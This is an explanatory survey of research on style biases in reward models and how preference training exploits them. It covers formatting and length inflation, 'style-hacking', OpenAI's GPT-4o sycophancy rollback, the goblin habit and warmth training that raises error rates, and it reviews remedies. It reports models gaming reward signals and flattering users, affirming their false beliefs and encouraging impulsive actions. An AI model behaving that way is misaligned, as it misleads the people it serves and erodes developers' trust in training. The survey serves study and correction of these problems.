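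Small imbalances in ordinary data can also produce a strong style bias in a reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested a model trained on the RLHFlow mixture, in which emojis are slightly less common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. It scored the version with emojis higher in only 15% of test pairs. It scored the version with bold text, which is slightly more common in the chosen responses, higher in 95.5%. Other models' biases were harder to predict from their training data. One trained on UltraFeedback usually scored the version without bold text higher, although bold text is slightly more common in that dataset's chosen responses.

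### How later training exploits the reward model

The researchers then used their reward models to train Llama 3 8B. The model wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the higher-scoring response relative to the lower-scoring one without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

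All four reward models tested made Llama use more bold text and lists, including the one whose training data contained neither. Selecting the best of five responses helps explain why. Suppose 20% of a model's responses contain bold text and the reward model always scores those higher. At least one of five responses will contain bold text 67% of the time, so 67% of the "best" responses will have it, compared with almost none of the "worst".

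The effect was stronger when training alternated between writing new responses and learning from their scores. The researchers started with a version of Llama that used less formatting and ran DPO in rounds of 20,000 prompts. After one round, the model used about as much formatting as it did after ordinary DPO on all 60,000 prompts, and by the end it used more. PPO, which scores new responses throughout training, also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO. In both PPO and DPO run in rounds, the model keeps producing more formatted responses for the reward model to score.

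### Reward models compared with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues used their rewritten response pairs to compare people with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable because only three people judged each pair, but the rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness and only about 15% for structure, which both people and reward models strongly preferred.

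The researchers also measured how each feature correlated with people's choices and with a reward model's choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model, so the reward model tended to favour features that people slightly disliked.

People usually rejected added jargon, but responses with jargon had won slightly more often than they lost in the training data, which is probably why the reward models gave them higher scores.

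Three AI judges, used without a reward model, chose the response that agreed more with the user about 75–85% of the time, while people were about evenly split. The reward models favoured agreement slightly less than people did. A developer who replaces human votes with votes from an AI judge could therefore train a model to agree with users more than the human votes would.

### What preference training changes inside a model

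In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) looked for style preferences inside the model instead of in its responses. They used an existing sparse autoencoder to break the activity of one layer of Gemma 2 into features with short descriptions, such as "dashes and em-dashes in text". They then added a small component that could turn these features up or down, and trained it to favour the chosen responses in UltraFeedback while leaving Gemma 2 itself unchanged.

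A language model sorted the features into groups using their descriptions. Style features covered formatting, punctuation and document structure. Alignment features covered ideas such as honesty, ethics and safety. In the 2-billion-parameter model, training raised style features' share of all active features by 155% and lowered alignment features' share by 44%. In the 9-billion-parameter model, style features' share rose by 256% and alignment features' share fell by 54%.

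The researchers then cancelled the component's changes to each group and measured the training loss, which is lower when the model favours the chosen responses more clearly.

| | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| All changes active | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features cancelled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features cancelled | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Cancelling the style changes did much more damage, so the component had relied mainly on style. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking". They also trained a version that couldn't adjust style features. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, was four points higher with the smaller model but less than one point higher with the larger one.

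This is weak evidence about ordinary preference training, because the component badly damaged the models' writing. The 9B model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on a set of maths problems from 76% to zero. A fully trained version of the same model kept its maths score. The style group was also broad and included features for punctuation in code.

The labels may have contributed too. Ferrao and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback labeled by the reward model ArmoRM, which scored bold text higher in 98% of the pairs that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested. The component may have learned ArmoRM's formatting bias rather than a preference that people share.

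### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

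OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. But it had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment. The incident is therefore only suggestive evidence that training on thumbs ratings increases sycophancy.

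OpenAI's checks before release had much the same weakness as the training. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but a trial that measures what users like can't easily detect a model that pleases them too much. OpenAI had no dedicated test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data and later called this the wrong decision.

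### The goblin habit

Rewards can also produce unintended habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

OpenAI traced much of this to an optional "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the personality tended to score responses with creature words higher than other responses to the same task.

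OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI also reused some of the model's responses as training examples, which could reinforce the habit. It later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training. It mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the mentions.

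OpenAI's goblin case shows that a style reward can affect responses far outside the setting where a developer applies it. A preference for jokes after playful prompts could likewise spread to serious prompts. OpenAI doesn't say that the reward came from human votes, so the case is not evidence that raters prefer responses that mention goblins.

### When a warmer tone makes answers less accurate

Training a model to change its tone can also change what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses to be warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They trained five models on the rewrites and tested them on medical questions, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

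On average, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when they stated a false belief. The warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm users' false beliefs.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. All but the smallest did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same responses. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so the training process itself did not explain the gap.

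However, the study trained the models to imitate examples, without using votes or a reward model. It therefore shows that learning a warmer tone can reduce accuracy, but not that training on votes for friendly responses would have the same effect. A developer who also rewards accuracy might avoid this loss of accuracy. Merely instructing three of the models to be warmer had smaller and less consistent effects.

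### Penalizing length

The simplest remedy for long responses is to subtract points for length. Singhal and colleagues tried this on all three datasets, but on two of them the reward failed to rise during training. On the third, RLCD, the penalty reduced the average length from 94 to 72 tokens, but the resulting model won only 44% of comparisons with the normally trained one.

They also tried balancing the data by discarding pairs until longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where responses became shorter than the original model's and beat those from normal training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to chance. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. None of the remedies they tried worked on every dataset.

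Newer methods can improve a model without making its responses much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with a standard algorithm increased its average response on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the rewards kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8. Responses first grew longer during training and then shrank, so the model seems to have kept most of its gains without the extra length.

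### Separating style from quality

Another approach gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for style, and trains their sum to predict the vote. During training, a penalty discourages the quality score from correlating with the amount of bold text or the number of list items, and encourages the style score to do so. The developer can then use only the quality score.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tried this on bold text and lists. Bold text is so rare that many batches of training data contain none, which makes the correlation unstable. To solve this, they grouped pairs with the feature together and skipped the penalty for batches without it. The table compares the results with those from deleting all pairs that contain either feature. The last four columns show accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models.

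| Method | Win rate with bold text | Win rate with a list | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two scores, bold text only, without grouping | 56.0% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two scores, both features, with grouping | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Deleting pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

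Deleting pairs removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. The version with two scores and grouping removed nearly all of the format preference with almost no drop in performance on this test.

But a reward model could ignore formatting that helps the reader without lowering its score on this test, because the researchers had removed the pairs in which only one response used bold text or a list. The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment strongly preferred structured responses, so a reward model with no preference for structure would disagree with them.

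Correcting one preference can also leave others in place or strengthen them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers had trained it to reduce several biases, though not format bias specifically. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts the reward model as it scores responses, without retraining it. This method addresses five style biases at once, including length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

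### Adding pairs that contradict the pattern

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models by training them on extra pairs. They started with pairs in which neither response had a particular feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response while leaving the chosen response unchanged. This gave the reward model more training examples in which the response with jargon was rejected.

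This reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed RewardBench scores. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreeing with the user. Before this training, the reward models favored structure about as much as people did and agreement with the user slightly less, so training them to score both features lower moved them further from human preferences.

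The method therefore works best when a developer already knows, from new human judgments, that the reward model likes a feature too much.

### Changing the labels

A developer can also correct individual votes. Movva and colleagues swapped Arena votes that went against refusals, then used the relabelled data both to recalculate the ratings and to train a reward model. After 1,000 swaps, the reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the original reward model had learned to prefer unsafe responses. Accuracy on other parts of the test, such as maths and following instructions, did not clearly change.

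This experiment concerned refusals, not style, and the researchers tested only the reward model, not a chatbot trained with it. Overruling a vote for a longer or better-formatted answer would also be harder to justify than overruling a vote for a dangerous one, since the length or formatting may have made the answer more useful to the voter.
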